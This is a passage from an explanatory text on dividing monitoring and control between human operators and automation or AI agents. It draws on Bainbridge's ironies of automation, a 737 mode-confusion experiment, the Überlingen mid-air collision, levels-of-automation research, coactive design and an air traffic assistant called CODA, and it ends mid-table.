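An operator who works with an AI agent has to keep track of the agent as well as the process. In 2023, Endsley described three kinds of awareness that people in such teams need: taskwork awareness, of the process itself; agent awareness, of the AI's behaviour and reliability; and teamwork awareness, of how the human and the AI are coordinating. In the grid example, the experimenter would also ask, for example, whether the agent is still receiving data from the northern line, and whether the agent or the operator is dealing with the two lagging stations.

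Agent awareness differs from a trust contour. An operator may know from experience that an agent performs poorly when data is missing, but fail to notice that data is missing now.

The National Academies committee wants people and AI systems to be aware of each other. It proposes that an AI maintain models of the task, its human teammates, and its own performance and limits, so that it can alert a person when it needs help. The committee calls the AI's model of itself "self-awareness", but says the term does not imply consciousness. Because people and AI systems use different sensors and interpret information differently, the committee expects many mismatches in their awareness. It leaves open how much awareness they need to share, and whether an AI performs better if it tracks its operator's state.

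More recent work suggests that the amount of awareness an operator needs varies. Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working with robots, and they distinguish the awareness a person has from the awareness the task requires at that moment. When a capable robot is working in easy terrain, its operator may need to know very little, and knowing too much can overload them. Senaratne and colleagues also describe a measure from earlier work, the delay between the moment a robot needs help and the moment the operator realises it. Unlike a freeze test, this measure doesn't require stopping the work, but researchers need an independent way to tell when the robot needed help.

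*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) turns the theories into ten requirements for AI systems that support operators, including continuous perception, projection, a record of how the system reached each conclusion, and monitoring of its own reliability. Hildebrandt calls the set "artificial situation awareness" and, like the National Academies, does not use the term to imply subjective experience. A language model that only answers questions fails most of the requirements. Hildebrandt argues that a group of AI agents sharing a structured database could in principle meet all ten, and outlines such a system for simulated air traffic control.

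In Hildebrandt's example, an aircraft turns left to avoid bad weather. One agent has already detected that the aircraft's path is converging with another's, and other agents estimate a conflict in four to five minutes. The system recommends solutions to the controller and marks them as urgent, but it can't issue instructions itself. If one agent predicts a conflict and another predicts that it will resolve itself, a supervising agent reconciles the predictions before the controller sees the result.

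This arrangement saves the controller from sorting out contradictions, but it may also remove a useful warning, because disagreement in a human team is often the first sign that someone is wrong. Hildebrandt's system does report its confidence to the controller, which preserves part of that warning. Hildebrandt recognises that agents built on the same underlying model are likely to make the same mistakes, and suggests using different models in safety-critical work. Otherwise, the agents may agree when all of them are wrong.

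The system would estimate the controller's state from signs such as traffic volume and how the controller uses the interface. These may indicate how busy the controller is, but they are weak evidence of what the controller believes. The Bakerloo assistant, by contrast, could identify which problem the Controller had missed.

Whether a machine can share awareness depends partly on the definition. In a 2015 reply, Endsley allowed that an artefact could have awareness if it were a "cognizant and independent decision maker". A gas analyser is not, but an AI agent that plans and acts comes much closer. In a 2017 report on autonomous weapons, discussed by Jones and colleagues, Suchman denied that automated systems can have the accountable awareness needed to distinguish legitimate targets. Suchman's objection concerns judgement and responsibility, so an agent could have all the right information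 and still lack this kind of awareness.

Researchers could freeze a control-room simulation and ask the operator and the AI agent the same questions. Matching answers would show that they had the same information, but not whether either would notice the other's mistakes, as colleagues on the Underground and in the traffic centre did. To test that, an experimenter could give the operator a false reading of the northern line and the agent the true one, then record whether the agent detects the operator's mistake and gets it corrected in time. Swapping the readings would test whether the operator does the same for the agent.

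## What goes wrong when automation takes over part of the work?

An operator who supervises a machine has to catch its mistakes and take over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process makes both tasks harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from aircraft cockpits, where researchers later tested parts of her argument.

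### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. But the designer's own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. The designer also leaves the operator the work that nobody could work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support. The operator usually still has to monitor the automation and take over from it.

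Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing above and below the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine do the work may control the process like a beginner. That person also can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

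Finding the fault requires knowing how the process behaves. People learn this mostly by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators who controlled plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. After a sudden failure, the operator has no time for this and has to act on very little information.

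When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, and controlling it will require unusual actions. The operator should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made it likely that they will be less skilled and busier.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A designer therefore can't avoid the problem by asking the operator only to watch and call for help. An alarm has to monitor the source instead, but then someone must notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

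When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the operator can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators rarely get to practise. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch to manual, apparently because they preferred to keep practising.

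### Which steps later evidence supports

The claim about watching has good experimental support, including the complacency experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. But the half-hour limit doesn't apply to every control room. The nuclear operators whom Mumaw and colleagues observed regularly had odd readings to investigate. Bainbridge allowed for such cases, noting that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work.

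Bainbridge's paper gives weaker support for the claim about manual skill. The studies it cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones and don't follow the same people before and after automation, so they show what skilled control looks like but not how quickly that skill fades.

Later research on cockpits and operating theatres supports the claim about timing. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe an "escalation principle": as a problem gets worse, people have to do more monitoring, reasoning and communicating. A computer that is awkward to direct therefore tends to add work when people are already busiest.

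Of these claims, David Woods and Nadine Sarter, then both at Ohio State University, examined the one about knowledge most closely. They reported one of their main experiments in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993).

### What twenty pilots failed to predict

The experiment concerned the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots enter targets, such as a route, speed or altitude, and the computer flies the aircraft to them. The computer has several modes, and the mode it is in determines what it controls and which targets it uses. It sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot at that moment, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, or when a climb is so steep that the aircraft would lose too much speed.

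A pilot makes a mode error by doing something that is right for one mode while the computer is in another. The error comes from mode confusion, which is a misunderstanding of what the computer is doing or will do next.

Twenty airline pilots, one at a time, flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the second pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular services and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training to fly it. An observer recorded what the pilots did, introduced failures and asked questions during quiet periods.

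Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had difficulty with seven less familiar tasks. Four of those tasks show the range of problems.

| Task | What the pilots needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 left out the disconnection |
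| Predict the mode labels during take-off | Two labels show when the automatic throttle is in charge and when the pilot can override it | 5 of 20 named both |
| Predict when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | It becomes available below 2,000 feet | 5 of 20 knew the height |
| Leave the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic | Three methods work | 3 of 20 knew all three, and 7 knew none |

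Three of the 16 pilots who forgot the automatic throttle realised their mistake as soon as the observer mentioned it. Sarter and Woods call this "inert knowledge", meaning facts that people can recite but don't use when they need them. Two others thought they would hold the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt this would work, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them.

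Pilots also made errors in flight. Eight of the 20, including five of the 14 experienced pilots, selected the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't descend. Five of the six trainees and two of the experienced pilots at least once entered new targets but forgot to switch on a mode that would use them. Experience seems to have helped much more with the second error than with the first.

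During the final descent, the experimenters switched off the simulated radio beam that guides the aircraft to the runway, and the beam's indicator vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display, so the disappearance of an indicator is evidently a poor warning.

The study didn't include an older cockpit, so it can't show whether pilots would have made fewer mistakes in one. Many of the results come from pilots' answers to questions, and a second pilot on a real flight might have caught some of the errors. The pilots' ignorance fits Bainbridge's claim that people don't keep knowledge they rarely use, but some of the pilots may never have learned the material. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job.

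### Why a silent machine is hard to monitor

An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operators didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover they have misunderstood the automation from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for instance when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend. By then they may have little time to recover.

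They found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the machine acts without an immediate command, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They describe aspects of cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent".

People who work side by side rarely leave each other so uninformed. On the Bakerloo Line, colleagues could overhear the Controller's calls and muttering and learn of decisions before the trains had moved. A mode change doesn't produce incidental cues like these, so the designer has to add a signal. In the 737, this was often just a change of label on a display, and a pilot who was looking elsewhere or didn't know what the label implied had no other cue.

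The flight computer, in turn, did not monitor the pilot. A colleague who saw the pilot enter a new altitude and then do nothing might have asked whether the pilot meant to descend. The computer stored the number and continued in its current mode. It responded to the buttons the pilot had pressed, but couldn't use the signs of intention that a colleague would have noticed. Because the pilot also hadn't recognized what the computer was going to do, the crew lost the chance to correct a misunderstanding early.

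Automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge points out that automatic control counteracts a change as it occurs, so the operator may see no trend until the change is too large to control. An operator working by hand would have to make larger and larger corrections, and would probably wonder why.

Woods and Sarter say that most breakdowns between crews and automation have no serious consequences because pilots develop ways to avoid or recover from them. Some pilots don't use certain features at all. One training manager said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off.

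### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The Swiss company Skyguide was controlling both aircraft from Zurich. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings, and interviews. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives times in Coordinated Universal Time, two hours behind local time.

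Two controllers were on the night shift when, at about 21:10, technicians began work on the computer system to rearrange the airspace sectors. The technicians switched the radar displays to a fallback mode, which no longer showed a visual warning when two aircraft were going to come too close. The controllers had not read the written notices about the work, and the notices did not explicitly state this effect. Nothing on the displays indicated that the warning was unavailable.

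At about 21:15 one controller went to rest in a lounge, as was usual on quiet nights. The other stayed with two assistants, one of whom left ten minutes later. At 21:23, technicians shut down the main telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. The remaining controller had at first refused to allow this, but agreed when a departing system manager asked again. The backup telephone system then developed a fault.

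By 21:30 the Boeing and the Tupolev were both at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. A delayed Airbus was also approaching Friedrichshafen airport. To handle it, the controller had to roll his chair to the next workstation, which used a different radio frequency and a radar display at a different scale. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen. During these minutes he paid more attention to the Airbus than to the other two aircraft.

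Both of those aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft without using equipment on the ground. It first warns the crew of traffic. If a collision still threatens, the systems in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

| Time | In the aircraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
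| 21:33:24 | The Tupolev crew are discussing an aircraft on their TCAS display | A conflict alert appears in the Karlsruhe control centre, and controllers there soon start telephoning Zurich |
| 21:33:49 | | The last moment when the Zurich controller could order a normal descent and keep the required separation |
| 21:34:30 | The Boeing's copilot leaves his seat to go to the lavatory | |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | The main telephones have been working for five seconds, but nobody has told the controller |
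| 21:34:49 | | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing, and both crews start to descend | |
| 21:35:00 | | A separate audible alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, then turns back to the Airbus |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio | The controller does not hear the report |
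| 21:35:24 | TCAS announces "increase climb" in the Tupolev | The radar display updates and clearly shows the Boeing's descent for the first time |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit. When TCAS announced "climb", a copilot sitting behind the two pilots pointed it out. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked "Descend?" and later pointed out the second climb instruction too. He had no official role on the flight, and nobody acted on his objection.

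The controller's instruction or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not also issued instructions. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS.

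### Why nobody saw the contradiction in time

On a fully staffed shift, a second controller would have compared the flight strips with the radar and warned the first about conflicts. The strips for both aircraft had reached Zurich about 20 minutes before the aircraft did. But neither strip showed where the routes crossed, so someone had to read them alongside the radar display. The controller didn't have time to do this while handling the Airbus. Managers had known for years that one controller often worked alone at night, and had tolerated it.

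The controller shared the room with the assistant, several technicians, a system manager and a specialist who was supposed to help controllers during the work. He didn't know what the specialist and the system manager were there to do. The assistants had no training in monitoring traffic, and said they avoided commenting on operations because some controllers thought it overstepped their role. The Underground assistant, by contrast, understood the Controller's work and was free to point out a problem.

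The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and the BFU believed it would have drawn the controller's attention in time. This judgement is plausible because a similar alert prompted controllers in Karlsruhe to try to telephone Zurich eleven times. After the main lines came back, three of their calls got through, but the controller didn't answer, probably because he thought the system was still out of service.

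Karlsruhe could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency. Its rules required it to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom it couldn't reach. The BFU agreed with the decision not to broadcast and thought a warning would have caused confusion without preventing the collision.

Once TCAS intervened, different people held parts of the information that both aircraft were descending, and they couldn't combine them. The Tupolev crew knew they had two opposite instructions, but had to infer that the Boeing's crew had probably received an instruction to descend. They had attended classes on TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator. Their operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions.

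The Boeing crew could hear the controller's calls to the Tupolev, but during the first call the captain was flying and handling the radio alone because the copilot was still returning to his seat. The crew did not report their own descent until 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, partly because the controller's conversation with the Tupolev occupied the frequency.

The controller knew only his own instruction to the Tupolev crew. TCAS did not transmit its instructions to the ground, so he depended on the Boeing crew's radio report, but the report came at the same time as a call from the Airbus at the other workstation. His radar display updated every 12 seconds. By the time it clearly showed the Boeing descending, the collision was eight seconds away. The BFU doubted that he could have found a safe solution even if he had been watching the display.

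TCAS used information from both aircraft but did not resolve the contradiction. The installed version could reverse its instructions, but only under conditions that this encounter did not meet. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and Eurocontrol calculated that it would have reversed the instructions and separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had followed their new instruction.

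The collision fits Bainbridge's claim about time and information. The controller returned to two aircraft that he had not been following closely, and gave his first instruction 43 seconds before they collided. The collision doesn't illustrate the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described, because both crews manoeuvred promptly.

### What changed afterwards

In October 2002, three months after the collision, BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. ICAO's procedures now require this, unless following the instruction would endanger the aircraft. Version 7.1 of TCAS can also reverse its instructions in more situations where one crew isn't following them.

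BFU also recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with others to cover breaks. It wanted a conflict alert that shows when it is unavailable and keeps sounding until the controller responds, and a telephone system that automatically redirects calls if the main lines fail. It asked ICAO to start developing a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers.

Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Its new controller training, scheduled to start in November 2003, covered stress, human error and when to ask colleagues for help.

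Requiring pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, over the controller settles which instruction takes priority, but it reliably protects both aircraft only if both crews obey. The controller still needs a radio call or data link to know what the crews are doing.

### Has automation made the work safer?

Accounts of accidents can make automation seem more dangerous than it is. Cockpit automation has reduced errors caused by tiredness and made navigation more precise and consistent. Woods and Sarter, who spent years documenting its problems, accept that it has improved safety in some ways. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people did better by hand when controlling a single variable, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

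The Überlingen accident also provides evidence for automation. The visual alert would probably have exposed the conflict early, and TCAS would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. An airline that removed these systems because of the accident would almost certainly make flying more dangerous.

A lower accident rate doesn't show how the remaining accidents happen. Suppose automation prevents 70 of every 100 accidents and causes 10 of a new kind. The total falls to 40, a large improvement, but a quarter of those 40 have a cause that didn't exist before. Adding more of the same automation might cause more of these new accidents.

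Statistics on causes can also mislead. Woods and Sarter note that analyses typically find that human performance contributes to 70 to 75 per cent of aviation accidents, which some people take as a reason to remove the human. At Überlingen, such a count would include the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, but not the alert the controller didn't know he lacked or the crew's ambiguous guidance. Woods and Sarter suspected that a significant part of the remaining risk came from accidents in which people and automation together mismanage a minor problem, but acknowledged that only future data could show whether that part was growing.

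### Types of failure

The cases involve six distinct failures:

- **Loss of skill:** Bainbridge's plant operator takes over after years of watching and sets the process swinging.
- **Missing knowledge:** Most of the 737 pilots did not mention that the automatic throttle could push the levers forward again after they abandoned a take-off.
- **Mode confusion:** Eight pilots selected the approach mode without lowering the target altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.
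- **Unnoticed failure:** Pilots looked straight at a display for minutes before realising that the guidance to the runway had disappeared.
- **Loss of a safeguard:** The Zurich controller worked without a visual conflict alert and did not know it was off.
- **Conflicting instructions:** The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

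## How should monitoring and control be divided between people and machines?

Several of these failures began with how designers divided the work. In the 737, for example, they had a computer control the throttle but gave pilots little sign of when the levers would move. The oldest method of dividing work assigns each task to the person or machine that does it better.

### Comparing strengths

In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts compared people with machines in a report on the future of air traffic control. The group rated people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time and using judgement. It rated machines better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating a routine, calculating and doing many things at once. Engineers still call this comparison Fitts's list, and they call assigning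 tasks to people and machines function allocation.

Parts of Fitts's list are out of date, since computers now recognise many patterns better than people do. His advice about the operator's role has lasted better. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, points out that he wanted operators to have active rather than passive roles. He also expected their skills to decline, three decades before Bainbridge did.

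Suppose a computer is better than a controller at predicting whether two aircraft will come too close, and the controller is better at deciding what to do about it. Under Fitts's list, the computer should predict and the controller should decide. But controllers prepare for such decisions by following the aircraft beforehand. A controller who no longer does this has to work out the situation from scratch when the computer reports a conflict, and may decide less well than expected under Fitts's list.

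### Stages and levels of automation

A designer can also automate part of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages at which a machine can take over. In a conflict between two aircraft, they might look like this:

1. **Acquiring information:** Radar detects the aircraft, and a computer displays their positions.
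2. **Analysing it:** The computer predicts that they will pass 3 nautical miles apart.
3. **Selecting an action:** The computer recommends turning one of them 20 degrees left.
4. **Implementing it:** The computer sends the instruction to the cockpit.

Each stage can have a different level of automation. At the third stage, a computer might list several possible turns, recommend one, carry one out unless the controller vetoes it, or choose one without consulting the controller. An ordinary conflict alert is highly automated at the first two stages and not automated at the last two.

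Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how much. A designer would first consider how each option affects the operator's performance, then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

### What more automation gains and loses

The main evidence on these effects is Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a later stage or a higher level counts as a higher degree. The researchers ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

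| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers found that more automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen recovery when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. They found no intermediate degree of automation that improved routine performance without worsening recovery.

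The drawbacks of automation seemed greatest when it moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is less certain because not all six experiments tested a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the situation.

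These correlations show how consistent the effects were but not how large. An improvement of one second counts as much as an improvement of one minute if both are statistically significant. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and they lacked the colleagues, records and years of practice that help control room staff recover.

One of the 18 experiments, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicates the explanation. It found that people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option. People benefited most from automation that carried out the action, but recovered less well if it failed. When the person and the computer generated options together, they performed worse than when either did it alone, so sharing a task does not always improve performance.

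Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in a real control room. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments on the parts. They prefer to study complex work and draw design principles from it. Their warning against treating the correlations as a formula is reasonable, but a designer would still be unwise to ignore nine experiments on recovery just because none took place in a control room.

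Averages can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a tool saves a controller 10 seconds on each of 1,000 conflicts, then fails on the next one, which takes the controller 60 seconds longer than usual to resolve. The tool has still saved more than two and a half hours overall, but if the aircraft in the last conflict are 50 seconds from colliding, the controller can't resolve it in time.

### Do levels leave out coordination?

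According to the National Academies, critics of automation levels object that the levels assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable. When a machine takes over a task, someone has to tell it what to do, track its progress and notice when it is no longer suitable. Levels describe who decides and acts but omit this extra work.

Two tools can have the same level of automation but differ in whether a controller can supervise them. For example, two tools might each turn an aircraft unless the controller objects. The controller can supervise the first, which draws the proposed turn on the radar two minutes ahead, but not the second, which displays a code in the corner of a separate screen for five seconds.

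IFATCA recommends abandoning levels of automation. It objects that a scale from SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, ends in full automation and so points towards eliminating the operator. Designers could safely eliminate the operator only if they foresaw every situation. Including full automation in a scale does not amount to recommending it, but a planner may still treat each step up as progress.

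According to the National Academies, David Kaber and Mica Endsley defend levels of automation on the grounds that they give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning, show different ways of sharing one function, and help researchers determine the effects on workload, awareness and performance. Kaber also had concerns about how useful the levels are in design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of these concerns.

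Parasuraman and colleagues had already warned in their original paper that automation changes what people do and can create new coordination demands. The critics are right that designers can't determine from a level of automation how to meet those demands. But the levels remain useful for describing who has authority, which any account of coordination must also include.

### Common ground and the ten challenges

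The critics' alternative starts from the idea of joint activity, in which each party's actions depend on the other's. The idea comes from the linguist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues argue that people can coordinate only if they can predict one another's attitudes and actions. They can do this because they share relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, called common ground. People in a joint activity also have a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards compatible goals and to repair the common ground when it breaks down.

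A pilot who reads back a controller's instruction maintains common ground with the controller. The readback shows that the pilot received the instruction, how the pilot understood it and what the aircraft will do next. If the pilot repeats the wrong altitude, the controller can correct it before the aircraft climbs or descends.

Klein and colleagues describe a common way for coordination to fail. One person assumes that another knows something, but the other doesn't know it and doesn't realize there is anything to ask about. Because no question comes, the first person becomes more confident in the assumption. Something similar happened at Überlingen, where the controller didn't know that the visual conflict alert was off and so had no reason to ask about it.

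Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), set out what a machine would need to do to take part in such work:

1. Keep to the basic compact, and signal when it can no longer do so.
2. Model what its partners are trying to do and whether they are in difficulty.
3. Be predictable to its partners, and be able to predict them.
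4. Accept direction.
5. Make its status and intentions obvious.
6. Notice and interpret its partners' signals.
7. Negotiate goals when circumstances change.
8. Treat plans as something to revise together.
9. Help manage attention, for instance by not interrupting at a bad moment.
10. Help keep down the effort that coordination requires.

The assistant on the Bakerloo Line did most of these things without being asked. The Boeing 737's flight computer accepted the pilot's instructions, but did very little to show what it was going to do or to interpret what the pilot intended.

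A design that meets one challenge can make another harder. A machine that reports everything it does makes its status obvious but takes up a lot of its partner's attention. Klein and colleagues also warn that a machine that adapts more to its user becomes less predictable.

According to *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), the two essentials are that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and that they can redirect it easily. Later work adds that each party must be predictable enough for the other to rely on. These requirements apply in both directions, since a machine needs to detect what the operator has done and uses alarms to direct the operator's attention.

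### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned these requirements into a procedure for engineers. They quote an older observation about assigning tasks: "if taken literally, problems of coordination are eliminated". Engineers using their procedure instead identify where the parties depend on each other.

A party is dependent if it lacks knowledge, skill, ability or a resource that a task requires. A "hard" dependency must be met for the work to continue, while a "soft" one is an opportunity for help that would improve the work. Engineers who consider only hard dependencies may overlook useful help, such as a warning from a colleague who happens to notice a mistake.

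Meeting one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog helps the person navigate, but the person now needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

An engineer using the procedure works through four steps:

1. Break the activity into tasks and list what each task requires.
2. Rate how well each party could perform each task alone, from fully reliable to unable.
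3. Rate how each party could help the other, and whether that help is essential or merely useful.
4. Work out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct for the help to succeed, then build it and check for new dependencies.

Suppose two airliners are flying at 35,000 feet on crossing paths. In six minutes they will pass 3 nautical miles apart, but the rules require at least 5. A controller works with an AI agent that can predict paths and suggest solutions but can't talk to pilots.

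| Task | Who can do it | Who can help | What each must be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the conflict | The agent, if its data are current. The controller, less reliably when busy | Each can catch what the other misses | Controller: the aircraft, predicted gap and time left. Agent: all instructions already given |
| Decide whether to act | The controller. The agent only in part, because it can't hear telephone agreements | The controller must tell the agent about agreements | Controller: what the agent assumes each aircraft will do. Agent: what the controller has agreed |
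| Choose a solution | Both, though the agent may not know about turbulence that pilots have reported | The agent can test the controller's idea. The controller can reject the agent's | Controller: effects on nearby aircraft. Agent: which solutions the controller has rejected |
| Instruct the pilot | Only the controller | The agent can display the call sign and new heading | Controller: the chosen solution. Agent: the instruction as spoken |
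| Check that the aircraft complies | Both | The pilot must read back the instruction. The agent can compare it with the aircraft's path | Controller: any mismatch. Agent: the instruction and the aircraft's path |

The table shows a problem that a level of automation would not. The agent needs the controller's spoken instructions to predict conflicts and to check whether aircraft comply. Without them, it may warn about a conflict that the controller has already resolved. The controller could type in every instruction, but that adds work. Speech recognition would avoid that but could get a heading wrong, so the controller would also need to see the transcribed instruction.

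The table also shows that the system has no backup for speaking to the pilot. The controller can still do all five tasks if the agent fails, but the agent can't take over if the controller is too busy to speak to the pilot. A designer could let a second controller use the radio, or let the agent prepare a text message that the controller sends with one press.

Besides observing the agent, the controller must be able to direct it, for example by telling it to stop suggesting left turns, and must know when to expect its warnings. If the agent normally reports a conflict six minutes ahead but sometimes waits until two, the controller can't assume from its silence that the next six minutes are free of conflicts.

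Johnson's team used coactive design to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, where it finished first among 26 teams directing simulated robots in three tasks. The result shows that engineers can use the method under pressure, but not how much the method contributed, because the teams differed in many other ways. An interdependence table also depends on the analyst's ratings, and doesn't show whether a busy operator has time to give the help it lists.

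### Designing a handover

People and machines can trade control, so that only one has it at a time, or share it by acting together. In a car with shared control, for instance, the driver and the computer both apply force to the steering wheel. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the two arrangements in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* and conclude that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading works better in simple ones. Trading control requires a handover, which can fail even if both parties are competent.

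A machine that hands a problem over to a person must warn them early enough for their action to take effect in time. Suppose an air traffic controller needs 10 seconds to notice a warning, 40 to understand the situation, 20 to choose a solution and 15 to instruct the pilot, and the aircraft then needs 60 seconds to turn far enough. That adds up to 145 seconds, so if the machine hands the problem over two minutes before the aircraft would come too close, the warning is 25 seconds too late.

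Designers can find ways to detect trouble earlier, help the controller understand it faster, or have the machine put the process into a safe temporary state, such as keeping two aircraft at different altitudes while the controller catches up. They should also test the design against the slowest reasonable response, because a warning time based on the average response would be too short in roughly half of cases.

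A person taking over from a machine needs to know the state of the process, what the machine's actions were meant to achieve, which actions are unfinished and why it is handing over control. In air traffic control, unfinished actions include instructions that pilots have not acknowledged. The person also needs to know what information is missing, since a display that has gone blank may look as if there is no traffic.

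In the Paris control room, a colleague stayed nearby for a few minutes after a controller took over a desk. A machine could also remain available after a handover, unless it has failed. In that case, a separate record of its recent actions would still be available.

During a handover, each party may think the other is in control, or both may act. A simple rule is that the current holder keeps control until the other explicitly accepts it. This keeps one party in control if a request goes unanswered, but a machine that has broken down can't keep control while it waits. The machine needs a fallback that works without either party, and the operator has to know that the fallback is active.

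### An assistant that adjusts how much it does

An assistant called CODA shows how these ideas might fit together. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) present CODA, which they designed for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. Its automation is both "adaptive", meaning that the system changes the division of work as circumstances change, and "adaptable", meaning that the controller can change it.

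CODA may take over only tasks that meet five conditions:

- The task doesn't create or change a safety-critical instruction.
- It has no immediate effect on the distance between aircraft.
- Its duration and consequences are limited.
- The controller can see, interrupt and reverse it.
- Nothing about the traffic or communications makes the delegation ambiguous.

The same action can therefore be allowed in one situation and forbidden in another. CODA may help with a change of speed that keeps traffic flowing smoothly, but not one that keeps two aircraft apart. It can't take over any task for an aircraft in a suspected conflict. When CODA "takes over" a task, it manages the task on its display but has no general authority to instruct pilots.

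It has three modes, which differ in what happens if the controller does nothing:

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
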